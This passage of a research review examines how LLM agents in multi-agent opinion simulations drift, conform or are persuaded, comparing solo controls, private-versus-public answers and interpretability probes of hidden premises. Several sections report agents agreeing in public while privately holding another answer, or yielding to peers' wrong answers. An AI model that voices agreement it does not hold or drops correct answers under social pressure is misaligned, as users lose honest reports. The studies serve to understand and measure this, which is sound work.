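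Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues conclude that interaction caused agents to lose their assigned positions. They are right about the changes of side, since none happened without peers. But interaction explains only part of the softening, because Claude Opus 5 agents moved about half as far alone as they did in discussion.

The control also can't show why discussion had this effect. With two equal camps, compromise and a return to a neutral default would both end near the middle of the scale. Reading the opposing arguments may have persuaded the agents or prompted the model to give its usual balanced answer.

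### The milder personas

With the mixed set, most models lost disagreement without any discussion. Dispersion started at 0.47 for every model.

| Model | Final dispersion in discussion | Final dispersion alone | Effect of discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.34 | 0.60 | −0.26 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.12 | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.21 | 0.35 | −0.14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.16 | −0.08 |
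| Claude Opus 5 | 0.16 | 0.14 | +0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.36 | 0.27 | +0.09 |

Claude Opus 5 agents converged just as much alone as they did together. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents converged about four fifths as much alone, and GPT-5.6 Sol agents about half as much.

The control changes the interpretation of two other results. GPT-4.1 agents moved modestly toward agreement in discussion, from 0.47 to 0.34. The same agents moved apart when they were alone, so the effect of discussion was much larger than that change. Claude Sonnet 5 agents also ended closer together after discussion than they began, but they would have ended closer still without it, so discussion preserved some of their disagreement.

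The same check weakens a claim about group identity. In one condition, Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues gave agents group labels based on their starting opinions and gave more weight to messages from an agent's own group. GPT-4.1 agents ended at 0.58, which they describe as outright polarization. But these agents reached 0.60 without hearing from any others, so the labels may only have stopped discussion from bringing the agents' opinions together.

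In another condition, agents named the peers they took seriously and then heard only from them. GPT-4.1 agents mostly chose peers with similar opinions, and their dispersion ended at 0.44. Claude Sonnet 5 agents showed a weaker preference for similar peers, and their dispersion ended at 0.31, slightly lower than when they heard from everyone. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol agents showed almost no preference for similar peers. When all agents started neutral, no group split, whether or not agents chose their peers.

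### How far these results extend

On a second issue, whether a four-day work week should become standard, the mixed groups ended with dispersions between 0.11 for Claude Opus 5 and 0.25 for Claude Sonnet 5. The models ranked in a similar order on both issues, with a rank correlation of 0.83, where 1 means identical order. However, GPT-4.1 groups agreed more on the second issue, ending at 0.21 compared with 0.34 on the first. The researchers report only discussion runs for the second issue, so it is unclear whether the differences between models without discussion would also recur.

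Doubling the group size to 20 agents and the length to 40 rounds did not change the general pattern for the five models retested. Each condition had only three to five runs, though, so the 60% for Claude Opus 5 comes from 30 agents. Both issues concern economic policy, all prompts were in English, and every group used a single model.

The researchers also point out that their control removes writing as well as reading. Writing a new argument every round may strengthen an agent's conviction or lead it to notice weaknesses in its case, and in the comparison, either effect would look like an effect of discussion. The solo runs in *Redundancy Is Not Independence* avoid this problem because the agents keep writing statements that no other agent reads.

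### Why other agents drifted alone

Chuang and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 agents moved toward the accepted view even without interacting, whereas the committed agents all stayed on their original sides. The experiments differ in at least four ways that could explain the different results.

The best direct evidence is for the effect of persona strength. Claude Opus 5 agents with mild personas lost 70% of their dispersion when alone. Those with committed personas started no farther than 0.7 from the midpoint and ended with a dispersion of 0.41, so they lost less than half. The committed agents also kept their original sides more often, partly because an agent that starts at only +0.1 needs just a small shift to cross the midpoint.

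The GPT-3.5 personas were closer to the mild kind, since their biographies gave no reason for the seeded belief. The prompt also told agents they could change or keep their belief. The committed personas connected the opinion to the character's job or principles.

Drift may also depend on whether the question has a factual answer. Training text can refute the claim that global warming is a hoax, but it can't settle whether governments should subsidize cars. Still, agents questioned alone can drift on open questions too. The 44% loss of variance occurred on contested topics, and Claude Opus 5's mild agents converged on the subsidy question without peers. No experiment here tests whether committed personas assigned a well-known falsehood, such as a flat Earth, drift when questioned alone.

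Newer models do not consistently hold their assigned beliefs more firmly. Among Anthropic's models, final dispersion in the mixed discussions rose from 0.08 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 0.36 for Claude Sonnet 5. Among OpenAI's models, it fell from 0.34 for GPT-4.1 to 0.12 for GPT-5.6 Sol. All of these models are much newer than GPT-3.5, so they may still all follow a strong persona better than it did.

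The fourth difference is memory of earlier answers. Chuang and colleagues collected ten independent reports from each agent, while Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues reminded agents of their recent scores. A model that sees its own answer tends to repeat it. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) found that the probability of the open model Qwen3.8-27B giving its earlier answer was 45.9% when it saw only the question and 93.0% when the prompt also contained that answer. Qian attributes the increase to the model having already stated an answer.

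Memory can't explain everything, because Claude Opus 5's mild agents had the same reminders and converged anyway. Independent reports also measure something slightly different from drift. An agent that rejects its seeded belief in a fresh report has failed to adopt it, whereas an agent that drifts over 20 rounds adopted the belief and then gradually gave it up.

### Why loyalty to the starting opinion fits some conversations

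In the small open models that Probine and colleagues studied, an agent's starting opinion had almost no weight. Results from commercial models seem to contradict this. Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues fitted several equations to the mixed discussions and compared them using a score that rewards accuracy but penalizes extra adjustable weights. The Friedkin-Johnsen equation, which gives weight to the starting opinion, ranked first in all five runs for GPT-4.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.

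An equation with a pull toward one shared opinion did best in four of five runs for Gemini, and one with a pull toward the ends of the scale did best in all five for Claude Sonnet 5. No equation was clearly best for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The control runs show that the Friedkin-Johnsen equation misses part of what happened. In the equation, an agent without peers can only average its current opinion with its starting one. These are the same at first, so its opinion should never change. In the control runs, though, GPT-4.1 agents moved apart and Claude Opus 5 agents came close to agreeing.

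The balanced starting opinions may explain why the equation still fits the discussions. The mixed set's opinions averaged about zero, so a pull toward the other agents and a pull toward a neutral default had almost the same effect, and both would appear as averaging in the equation. Gemini's result is consistent with this explanation, because its shared opinion was −0.29, far enough from zero for a fit to separate the two pulls. Groups with mostly supporters or mostly opponents would test this better.

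The studies also differed in which influences their equations included. Probine and colleagues added a bias term to the Friedkin-Johnsen equation, so it could account for both loyalty and bias. Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues tested the pull toward a shared opinion as an alternative to Friedkin-Johnsen. Their prompts also reminded agents of recent scores, which may have made opinions more stable.

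Differences in measurement may have pushed the small-model results the other way. Probine and colleagues scored starting opinions from prompts and later ones from posts, and a mismatch between the two measures could hide agents' loyalty to their starting opinions as well as create apparent drift.

Among the commercial models, the evidence for loyalty is also stronger for Claude Opus 5 than for GPT-4.1. When the researchers predicted a whole discussion from its starting opinions, the Friedkin-Johnsen equation had a typical error of 0.127 for Claude Opus 5, compared with 0.353 when they assumed that no opinions changed. For GPT-4.1, the errors were 0.195 and 0.260, a much smaller improvement. In the larger GPT-4.1 runs, the equation with a shared opinion performed best three of five times.

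### Instability, conformity and persuasion

A control can also help separate the effect of knowing what peers think from the effect of reading their reasons. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, with five GPT-4o agents answering difficult multiple-choice exam questions. The agents had no personas or seeded beliefs. Each first answered alone, and the researchers kept 1,040 questions on which the five disagreed, giving 5,200 agent-question pairs.

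Every agent then answered each question again under three conditions, always starting from the same first answer. In one, it reconsidered without seeing anyone else's answer. In another, it saw only its peers' answers, and in the third, it also read their reasoning. The researchers sorted the 5,200 pairs by the pattern of changes.

| Pattern | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Instability: changed when reconsidering alone | 1,923 | 37.0% |
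| Conformity: stable alone, but adopted a peer's answer after seeing only answers | 960 | 18.5% |
| Persuasion: stable in both of those conditions, but adopted a peer's answer after reading reasons | 487 | 9.4% |
| Other changes | 143 | 2.8% |
| No change in any condition | 1,687 | 32.4% |

Instability was therefore more common than conformity and persuasion combined. Of the 3,277 pairs that were stable alone, 29.3% showed conformity. Agents changed 46.9% of their answers after seeing their peers' choices, and without the solo condition, a researcher might have attributed all of those changes to the peers. In more than half of those cases, the agent also changed its answer when it reconsidered alone.

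Even the 29.3% may be too high, because it depends on a single solo answer. On a second set of questions, two identical requests to GPT-4o produced different answers 22.4% of the time. Some agents that looked stable would probably have given a different answer if asked again, and if that answer happened to match a peer's, the method would count the change as conformity.

The wording of the control also affects how much change is attributed to instability. Starting from the same earlier answers, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of them when asked to "answer this question again" and 16.7% when asked to "reconsider".

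The share of changed answers varied even more between models than between wordings. On the main set of questions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9% of its answers when asked again alone, while Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1%. Qwen3-Plus changed only 47.8% after seeing its peers' choices, so peers seem to have made its answers more stable. Each model's figures come from the questions on which its own agents disagreed, so the questions differ between models.

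Agents with allies conformed less. Among GPT-4o agents that began with the correct answer and kept it when no peers were present, 68.4% switched to a peer's wrong answer when none of their four peers agreed with them. The figure was 41.6% with one ally, 22.4% with two and 6.3% with three. Allies may not explain the whole difference, since an agent that disagrees with everyone may also be less sure of its answer. But if allies do reduce conformity, a lone contrarian should give in more readily than a committed opponent of car subsidies with four allies.

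The last kind of change, which Hao and colleagues call "reasoning-only peer adoption", is hard to equate with being convinced by a good argument. Of the 487 cases, agents switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 166, from a wrong answer to a correct one in 146, and from one wrong answer to another in 175.

Another experiment tested what kind of text causes these changes. The researchers told a model that it had previously given the correct answer, then showed it a peer's wrong answer. The table shows how often the model adopted the peer's answer.

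| What the peer provided | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only its answer | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| A claim that the answer is correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| General text that doesn't solve the question | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| Plausible but wrong reasoning | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

GPT-4o became more likely to accept the wrong answer when the peer added text that contained no argument. DeepSeek became less likely to accept it, and Qwen hardly changed. All three accepted it most often when the peer's reasoning addressed the question. That reasoning was also longer than the text without an argument, so length may explain part of the increase. The researchers deliberately chose cases in which GPT-4o had seemed easy to mislead, so these rates would be lower in an ordinary discussion.

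These experiments measure how easily models abandon their own answers to questions that have a correct answer. An agent given a contrarian belief may also hold a view its model never favored, so instability alone could return it to the model's default view.

### Fifty questions about opinions

Qian found much less change when models debated questions without a correct answer. The study used 50 questions on political and social issues from international surveys, such as whether university matters more for boys than for girls. Two or three models each gave their own opinion, chose one of the survey's answers, and replied to one another for four or five turns. As in the exam experiment, the models had no personas or seeded beliefs.

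Some groups used three copies of GPT-5.6 Terra, some used three different versions of GPT-5.6, and others combined GPT-5.6 Terra with the open models Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling. Qian's prompt for each turn included an instruction to seek common ground, challenge the other position, or simply reply.

The tone of the prompt strongly affected how much agreement models expressed, but their answers to the survey question hardly changed. Depending on the group, models strongly agreed with the previous message in 71% to 96% of friendly turns and only 10% to 19% of hostile ones. In two-model debates, they switched answers in 4.1% to 5.2% of the turns Qian sampled. Across all groups, 92.2% to 96.6% of final answers matched the initial ones.

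Most switches followed a clear concession. When a peer disagreed and the model strongly agreed with the criticism, it changed its answer every time in both kinds of GPT-5.6 group and 55% of the time in the mixed groups, though there were only 16 to 20 such turns per kind of group. When the model continued to disagree, it switched at most 3.1% of the time.

Forcing models to disagree didn't change many answers either. In 300 cases, Qian secretly instructed one model in a mixed pair to oppose the other's central conclusion. The share of recipients that strongly agreed with the reply fell from 50.0% to 6.3%, but the share that changed their survey answer rose only from 6.4% to 7.7%.

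Qian also compared each peer's argument with neutral text of about the same length, to check whether any effect came from the argument or just from the extra reading. Models then rated their own earlier statement from 1 to 7. When both models leaned toward disagreement, Qwen3.8-27B's rating averaged 5.81 after the argument and 6.74 after the neutral text. Inkling's barely differed, at 6.84 and 6.97. The arguments therefore weakened Qwen's support for its earlier reasoning but usually didn't change its answer.

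There was no solo condition to show whether peers or instability caused the changes in survey answers, but there were few changes to explain. The contrast with GPT-4o's 37% instability is less surprising given that GPT-4o was reconsidering difficult exam questions on which its own copies had already disagreed, while Qian's models stated their current answer as part of each reply.

This stability doesn't show that a model would keep an opinion assigned by a prompt. The models in Qian's debates began with their own opinions, so a tendency to return to their default views would have kept those opinions stable.

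GPT-5.6 Sol took part in both kinds of experiment. When it debated its own opinions, it ended with a different survey answer in 5.5% of two-model debates and 1.5% of three-model debates. When its agents discussed car subsidies with committed personas, 10% of them changed sides, and they moved twice as far on average as they did alone. The comparison is rough because the subsidy discussions lasted longer and involved more agents, but it suggests that this model defends its own opinions more firmly than assigned ones.

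## Whether agents change their minds or only their statements

An agent that stops defending a contrarian belief may have been persuaded by the arguments. It may instead be complying, agreeing in public while still giving its earlier opinion in private. Or it may only have been playing a role, with the accepted view as the model's answer all along. Hao and colleagues' division of changed exam answers into instability, conformity and persuasion doesn't settle which of these happened, because it sorts changes by what the agent had read, not by whether the agent still held another opinion.

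A "private" answer here is one an agent gives in a separate call whose output the other agents never see, though the prompt usually still contains the persona and the conversation. The table shows what each reading predicts for an agent that has publicly given up its seeded belief.

| Reading | Private answer after the discussion | Out-of-character answer before the discussion | Traces inside the model |
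|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | New opinion | Seeded belief | Mainly the new opinion |
| Compliance | Seeded belief | Seeded belief | Seeded belief, even after giving in |
| Role-play | Either | Model default | Model default, from the start |

The readings can overlap, since a model playing a character can also play that character changing its mind.

### Agreement in tone

Some of what looks like giving in may be politeness. Mooney, Woldense and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?*, tested whether agents talk consistently with the opinions they report. Each agent rated a statement, such as that taxes help to meet society's needs or that Coca-Cola is better than Pepsi, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The researchers then paired agents to talk, and another model scored from 1 to 5 how much each pair agreed by the end.

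Pairs of Qwen2.5-7B agents with opposite opinions averaged between 3.5 and 3.7 for agreement, and fewer than 1% of all conversations scored below 3. If opposed agents disagreed as strongly as like-minded agents agreed, their average would be about 1.8. Two agents who both strongly disliked something also agreed less than two who both strongly liked it. All seven small models in the study failed the tests for both inconsistencies.

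The judge was a small model, usually Llama-3.1-8B, and may have mistaken politeness for agreement. The researchers asked for opinions only before the conversation, so we can't tell whether the agents still held them afterwards. But if agents sound this agreeable while holding opposite opinions, a researcher who scores only their messages may record drift that didn't happen.

### Private answers before and after

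Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney (2024), in *Persona Inconstancy in Multi-Agent LLM Collaboration*, compared agents' private answers before and after a discussion. They gave GPT-3.5 agents national personas and survey questions about international relations, such as whether Ukraine should join the European Union. They kept only agents whose first answers matched real survey responses from their assigned country. Groups of five then debated, and an interviewer asked each agent the question again in private.

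In private, 54% of the agents that had disagreed with all four others kept their opinion. The other 46% changed it, mostly to the group's answer. Peer influence can't explain all of these changes, because 31% of the agents in the majority in the same debates also changed their answers, as did 15% of agents in groups that had agreed from the start.

The 54% who kept their opinion were complying if they had voiced a different one during the debate, but it is unclear how often they did, because the paper's text gives about half and its table gives 73%. The same column of the table gives 84% for groups that agreed from the start, which had no opposing opinion to comply with, so the column may be mislabeled.

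Persuasion can't explain some of the changes, because the agent that opened a debate sometimes voiced a new opinion after learning only which nationalities were taking part. In cooperative discussions, agents also spoke as if they had a different nationality in about one of every 200 messages. These slips are more a sign that agents held their roles loosely than that they changed their minds.

In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, YS (2026) created conditions that favor compliance. In each of 100 scenarios, 20 agents discussed a policy, such as a full-time return to the office. Sixteen had a "private belief" against the policy, and four supported it. The opponents' prompts encouraged them to fit in and suggested that most others favored the policy. Across eight models, 64% to 94% of the opponents conformed in public, and 52% to 92% still did after YS removed both elements from the prompts.

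YS concludes that the conformity comes from interaction, not instructions. But the shortened prompt apparently still described who had endorsed the policy, often in terms that made dissent risky. It also still labeled the agent's opinion as private, which could suggest keeping quiet about it. YS asked for private opinions on the policy only before the discussion, so the opponents who went along may have changed their minds or merely complied.

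The opponents usually stayed quiet even after hearing that most of the group agreed with them, so seeming to be alone probably doesn't explain most of their silence. In a further test with four models, one agent announced that 80% of the group had opposed the policy in an anonymous poll. Public opposition then rose by more than 30 percentage points in 36% of scenarios for Llama 3.3 70B, 25% for GPT-4o, 8% for GPT-4o-mini and none for Kimi-K2.7.

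In *Believed but Not Said*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026) had ten agents discuss a factual question for 16 rounds and asked for their private answers after every round. One or three of the agents kept asserting the same false answer, and the others had no seeded belief. With three agents asserting it, the others gave the false answer in private after 51.6% of their turns but endorsed it in public in only 19.7%. This is the reverse of compliance, in which agents agree in public without changing their minds. When no agent kept asserting the false answer, only 0.6% of agents ended up giving it.

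In one discussion, an agent called Grace answered privately that the painter Jan van de Cappelle was born in Orchies, although the correct answer was Amsterdam. In the chat, it only asked why the group had found two different answers.

Agents gave their own views in private, not just reports of what the group had said. When the researchers asked agents specifically for their own view, 86.4% of the false answers stayed false and 9.1% reverted to the true answer. In 13.7% of cases, an agent reported that the group had settled on the false answer but gave the true one as its own.

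This apparent persuasion may not last, because the prompt for each private question included up to five rounds of conversation. The agents might answer differently without those messages. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, many models returned to the correct answer once a summary replaced the discussion.

Agents may also concede publicly before their private answers change. Huang and colleagues looked at agents that held the true answer and spoke first in a round, before that round's other speakers could influence them. Of those that endorsed the false claim, 27.8% gave it as their private answer afterwards, compared with 1.8% of those that corrected it. The agents that endorsed the claim may already have been less sure, so this doesn't show that conceding caused the change.

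The results of YS and of Huang and colleagues conflict partly because the two studies count vague messages differently. YS counts a neutral statement by an opponent as conformity. Huang and colleagues don't count hedging or ignoring a claim as endorsement, and agents did one or the other in 58% of the turns with a false private answer. An agent that avoids the issue is therefore evidence for compliance in YS and against it in Huang and colleagues' study.

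### Questions in and out of character

Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, tried to separate an agent's opinion from its role. Two agents debated one of 20 topics, such as the death penalty or free college, for 20 turns. Ko and Geiping told one agent in its prompt that it "intrinsically" believed the case in favor, and told the other that it believed the case against. They then had the agents rate statements about the topic, both by the agent's own stance and by how correct the statement was, given the conversation so far.

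The two questions produced very similar results. If the role affected only what agents said in character, their answers to the second question should have stayed near the model default. But the assigned role and the whole conversation were still in the prompt when agents answered the second question. Ko and Geiping expected this question to reduce the role's influence, not remove it, and they give no figures for the comparison. Removing the role while keeping the conversation would be a stronger test.

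The "attractor states" of the title are characteristic ways of talking that a model's conversations settle into, whatever the topic. Ko and Geiping paired different models to see how these states interact. Agents running on Gemini, GPT and Qwen tended to move toward neutral positions whichever side they were assigned, and some GPT agents that opposed a proposal came to support it. Grok agents stayed strongly supportive throughout, but this may partly reflect Grok's default, since it also leaned toward support when it had no assigned side.

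Agents could also start to sound alike without agreeing. When two different models debated, their final messages were on average 24% closer to each other than when each model debated a copy of itself. Grok's messages became more like its partners', but Grok and its partners still held different stances. In a debate about school uniforms, GPT-4o mini and Gemini Flash Lite ended up exchanging compliments and added little further argument.

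The study covered social and policy controversies, such as the death penalty and binge watching, so it doesn't show whether an agent with a belief that contradicts known facts would also answer similarly in and out of character.

### A premise that nobody states

Even a private question reveals only the answer an agent gives, not other answers the model may have worked out along the way. Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, looked for these unstated answers inside four open models. They first tried to detect an agent's own answer when it had been told to state a different one. This failed in all 1,000 cases, so they looked instead for an unstated step in the model's reasoning.

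Each question takes two steps to answer. To name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands, a model must identify the country, Spain, and then its capital, Madrid. Spain is the "bridge", and nobody mentions it. The agent first answers alone. Three scripted peers then all give the same wrong answer, such as Rome, and the agent answers again. If it switches to Rome but the model still represents Spain internally, the model has kept the premise of the abandoned answer.

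A model processes text in a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers. Ni and Zou took these numbers at the point where the second answer begins and used a tool called the Jacobian lens to convert them into a ranking of the words, or parts of words, that the model was disposed to produce. They counted the bridge as present in a layer if it ranked in the top 100 of a vocabulary of at least 128,000.

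The score is the rate at which the original bridge appeared in the top 100, minus the rate for an unrelated bridge, averaged over layers the researchers chose in advance, so a score of 0.85 doesn't mean that 85% of agents kept their premise. In the table, "hidden" refers to runs in which "(answer submitted)" replaced the agent's first answer in the prompt.

| Model | Gave in, first answer visible | Bridge score | Gave in, first answer hidden | Bridge score |
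|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 89% | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 73% | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 36% | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.03 | 71% | 0.25 |

When agents could see their first answer, those that gave in still represented the original bridge in three of the four models, but barely did so in Llama. With the first answer hidden, they represented it in all four. The models can therefore work the premise out again from the question without rereading their earlier answer.

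The traces were often faint. When Ni and Zou counted only the top ten words, the score with the first answer visible fell to 0.12 for Qwen3.5-4B and zero for the others. But a low score doesn't prove the premise is gone. When a coordinator told agents to state a particular answer whatever they believed, the bridge scored only 0.25 for Qwen3.5-4B and at most 0.04 for the others, even though nobody had tried to persuade the agents.

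Agents that gave in also represented a bridge to the peers' answer, more than agents that had only seen that answer mentioned. This might suggest that they had accepted the peers' reasoning, but it may reflect only an association between words, because outside the questions about capitals, a wrong answer usually fits many possible bridges.

Ni and Zou then tested whether the original bridge could still affect the answer by pushing the model's internal numbers toward it. The original answer became the most likely next output in 41% of cases for Qwen3.5-4B and 19% for Qwen3.6-27B, compared with 8% and 9% when they pushed toward an unrelated bridge. The push had no such effect in Gemma or Llama.

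Pushing directly toward the original answer restored it in 66% to 98% of cases across the four models, so the method could change every model's output. Ni and Zou describe the bridge results as exploratory, partly because they picked the most effective push strength after running the tests. The evidence for the larger Qwen model is also borderline. The bridge could still affect answers in Gemma and Llama, where no effect appeared, since the researchers tried only one kind of push.

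### From known facts to seeded beliefs

Ni and Zou's agents had no seeded beliefs. They gave up correct answers to factual questions that their models could already answer. For each model, only 3% to 9% of the facts in the main dataset met that condition. Ni and Zou describe what they detected as "a represented premise, not a belief".

A contrarian agent is in nearly the opposite position, because its prompt supplies the false belief and the model's training supplies the accepted view. The experiment is still relevant because it shows that a model can compute the basis for one answer while the agent states another. An agent told to deny climate change might therefore represent the accepted view while it argues that warming is a hoax, as the role-play reading predicts. The experiment gives no reason to think that an agent that has dropped the hoax theory still secretly holds it.

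Role-play also seems the best explanation for why Chuang and colleagues' GPT-3.5 agents moved toward the accepted view when questioned alone, with no peers to persuade or pressure them. It only partly explains the behavior of the Claude Opus 5 agents with committed personas in the car-subsidy experiment. They kept their sides when alone, and some gave them up only in discussion, so their roles didn't simply wear off. The opposing arguments may have persuaded them, or may have prompted the model to stop playing the part. Researchers could test which happened by showing the model the same arguments without the persona and checking whether its own answer changes.

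## Attempts to make contrarian beliefs last

When contrarian agents drift back to the model's default view, a simulation loses the contrarians its designers wanted to study. Researchers have tried to prevent this by telling agents to be stubborn, writing beliefs into a fixed part of the prompt, changing how agents converse and training the model further. A realistic agent keeps its belief when nobody argues against it but holds it somewhat less strongly when somebody does, as real believers did in the debunking experiments. If agents' beliefs never weakened, every information campaign would look useless in the simulation.

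Some agents given a contrarian belief never hold it. Brockers and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B write the thoughts of someone who strongly disagrees that vaccinations are necessary for public health, then gave the resulting texts to agents. One text described vaccines as toxic and overprescribed, and the agent that received it scored −1.98 on the scale from −2 to +2. Another began with a note that a conversational AI does not promote anti-vaccination views, and the agent that received it scored +1.99 before the discussion started. A researcher who assumed that the prompt had worked would mistake this score for a sudden change of belief.

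### Telling agents to be stubborn

The simplest remedy is to give agents an extra instruction. Chuang and colleagues wrote two versions meant to induce confirmation bias, the tendency to favor information that fits what one already believes. The weak version tells agents to lean toward information that supports their views and to be more doubtful of information that contradicts them. The strong version tells them to believe only supporting information and "completely dismiss information that contradicts your beliefs".

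The table shows the results for GPT-3.5 agents, averaged over the 15 factual topics. Every group started with a mean of 0 and a dispersion of 1.49.

| Wording of the claim | Instruction | Final mean | Final dispersion |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | None | −1.33 | 0.60 |
| False | Weak | −0.96 | 0.87 |
| False | Strong | −0.90 | 1.24 |
| True | None | +0.52 | 0.66 |
| True | Weak | +0.56 | 0.95 |
| True | Strong | −0.10 | 1.52 |

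Chuang and colleagues point out that stronger confirmation bias also leaves groups more fragmented in classical models. But the strong instruction comes close to telling the agents to produce this result. The agents can't look anything up, so their only new information is what strangers tweet, and an agent that dismisses every tweet it disagrees with has no reason to change its mind. With true claims, the mean and dispersion of the groups' beliefs ended almost exactly where they began, so the groups had mostly kept the disagreement that the researchers gave them.

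When the agents kept a running summary instead of a full record, dispersion under the strong instruction ended at 1.65 for true claims, higher than at the start. Some agents must therefore have moved to more extreme views, for example from slight to strong support.

The instructions also weakened the pull toward the accepted view without removing it. This pull, again roughly estimated as half the difference between the means for true and false wordings, fell from 0.93 with no instruction to 0.76 with the weak one and 0.40 with the strong one. Something other than persuasion probably causes the remaining 0.40, because these agents were told to ignore opposing messages. GPT-3.5 agents also drifted when Chuang and colleagues questioned them alone, and an instruction about how to treat incoming information does little to prevent that drift.

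The effect also depends on the model. For GPT-4 agents discussing the science topics, the weak instruction hardly changed the final dispersion (from 0.78 to 0.81 for false claims), while the strong one raised it to 1.50. Vicuna agents converged even under the strong instruction, with a dispersion of 0.73 for false claims, but no longer on the truth. Their mean for false claims rose from −0.38 to +0.49, slightly above their mean for true ones.

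The weak instruction leaves agents open to persuasion, but it doesn't keep a group's opinions diverse for long. In *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, 13 of the 25 agents had almost the same sentence in their prompts, and the groups still lost 70% to 86% of their variance in opinion on average, depending on the network. The researchers didn't test groups without the sentence, so it may have slowed the loss.

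Giving a character reasons for its opinion may work better than telling it to be stubborn. In the car-subsidy experiment, the committed agents had such reasons in their personas. All of them kept their side when alone, and most kept it in discussion. This behavior is closer to how a persuadable holdout should act. However, there is no accepted view on subsidies, so the result may not apply to an agent that has to deny a well-known fact.

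### Beliefs with a strength attached

A stubbornness instruction applies to everything an agent believes. Bilgin, Sami and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Belief Boxes and Open-mindedness on Persuasion*, tried a more specific method. They gave each agent a "belief box", a list in its prompt of the statements it believes, each with a strength from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). A separate instruction sets how open-minded the agent is. They describe the intended effect of an argument with a simple equation:

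v′ = v + λa

Here v is the current strength of a belief, v′ is the new strength, a is the force of the argument, and λ is the agent's open-mindedness, from 0 to 1. Suppose an agent holds a belief at strength 5 and hears an argument with a force of −3. With λ = 0 the belief stays at 5, with λ = 0.5 it falls to 3.5, and with λ = 1 it falls to 2. In principle, this allows for both agents that can be persuaded and agents that cannot.

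At set points in the debate, such as the end of a round, the program prompts the model to reassess the belief in light of what the agent has heard. The model, rather than the program, determines the belief's new strength, so its own leanings can affect how forceful it rates an argument and how much it makes an open-minded character yield.

Bilgin and colleagues tested the open-mindedness setting on 46 cases from professional ethics. One case asks whether an insurance professional's sale of a policy was bad-faith misconduct. The dataset records which side won the original argument (here, the side that saw no misconduct). The researchers gave an agent one side's belief, showed it an argument for the other side and asked whether it had changed its mind.

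Agents with higher open-mindedness settings changed their minds more often in all three models tested, Llama 3.3 70B, Phi-4 and GPT-4o-mini, but how often they did so at a given setting depended on the model. GPT-4o-mini agents rarely changed their minds, especially at the two lowest settings, while Phi-4 agents changed theirs most often of the three at every setting above those two. A researcher who wants a certain degree of stubbornness would have to calibrate the setting for each model.

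A personality questionnaire would be a poor way to measure how readily an agent changes its mind. Llama and GPT-4o-mini agents scored highest for open-mindedness at the third or fourth of the five settings, although the fifth was meant to produce the most open-minded agents. Llama agents also scored higher than Phi-4 agents, but Phi-4 agents changed their minds more often at the two highest settings.

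Greater open-mindedness made agents more likely to abandon their belief, whether they were on the winning or the losing side. The setting therefore controls how easily an agent changes its mind rather than how well it judges arguments. A realistic believer would also need to respond more to good arguments than to bad ones.

Agents were also more persuasive when they defended a statement in their belief box, and less persuasive when the box contained its opposite. But even with a belief box, outnumbered agents tended to adopt the majority's belief, to a degree that varied with the size of the majority.

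The near-zero weights on starting opinions in Probine and colleagues' experiments suggest that keeping a belief in the prompt may not be enough to preserve it in a long conversation. Akbar and colleagues stored beliefs outside the model. This is more reliable, but only because a rule set by the researcher then determines how opinions change, as in the simulations that language models were meant to improve on.

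### Anchoring agents to their private answers

Other remedies leave the agent's character alone and change the conversation. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* tested three of these. The most elaborate, called Private Anchor, tries to stop agents from following the group just to fit in. It works as follows from the second round on:

1. The agent writes a private reply that nobody else sees. From the third round, it writes two of these independently.
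2. The program sets a "self-trust" value between 0.75 and 0.95. The value is higher when the two private replies agree and the agent reports high confidence. It goes to the maximum when at least two neighbors, and about a quarter or more of all neighbors, have recently moved in the same direction to follow the group.
3. The program calculates an anchor, which is the agent's private opinion times the self-trust value, plus the neighbors' average public opinion times the remainder.
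4. A second model compares the agent's next private reply with the anchor. If the agent has moved and gives a reason, the move counts toward the next anchor. If it has only followed the group, the program corrects for the move.
5. The agent writes its public reply. The prompt shows the self-trust value as a percentage and tells the agent to lean on its own view.

Suppose an agent's private belief is −0.67 and its neighbors average +0.33. The anchor is −0.62 with a self-trust of 0.95 and −0.42 with a self-trust of 0.75. The method is interesting here because the distinction in its fourth step is meant to allow persuasion while blocking conformity.

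The researchers compared it with two alternatives. In role grounding, each agent first writes one sentence about how the topic looks from its occupation, then has to use that sentence in its reasoning. In order-balanced debate, the agent answers twice, with a different side's arguments first each time. The program records a change only if both answers move in the same direction, and it records the smaller of the two moves. It also brings back recent arguments from a side that has nearly disappeared. If an agent holds the same non-neutral opinion for two rounds, a separate writer argues the opposite case to it.

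The table covers 108 group runs for each method. All groups started with an average variance of 0.573.

| Method | Variance after ten rounds | Runs with more variance than the ordinary discussion | Average round by which variance had halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 0.113 | – | 2.8 |
| Private Anchor, public replies | 0.179 | 65 | 3.9 |
| Private Anchor, private replies | 0.169 | 68 | 2.9 |
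| Role grounding | 0.187 | 74 | 3.6 |
| Order-balanced debate | 0.226 | 84 | 4.0 |

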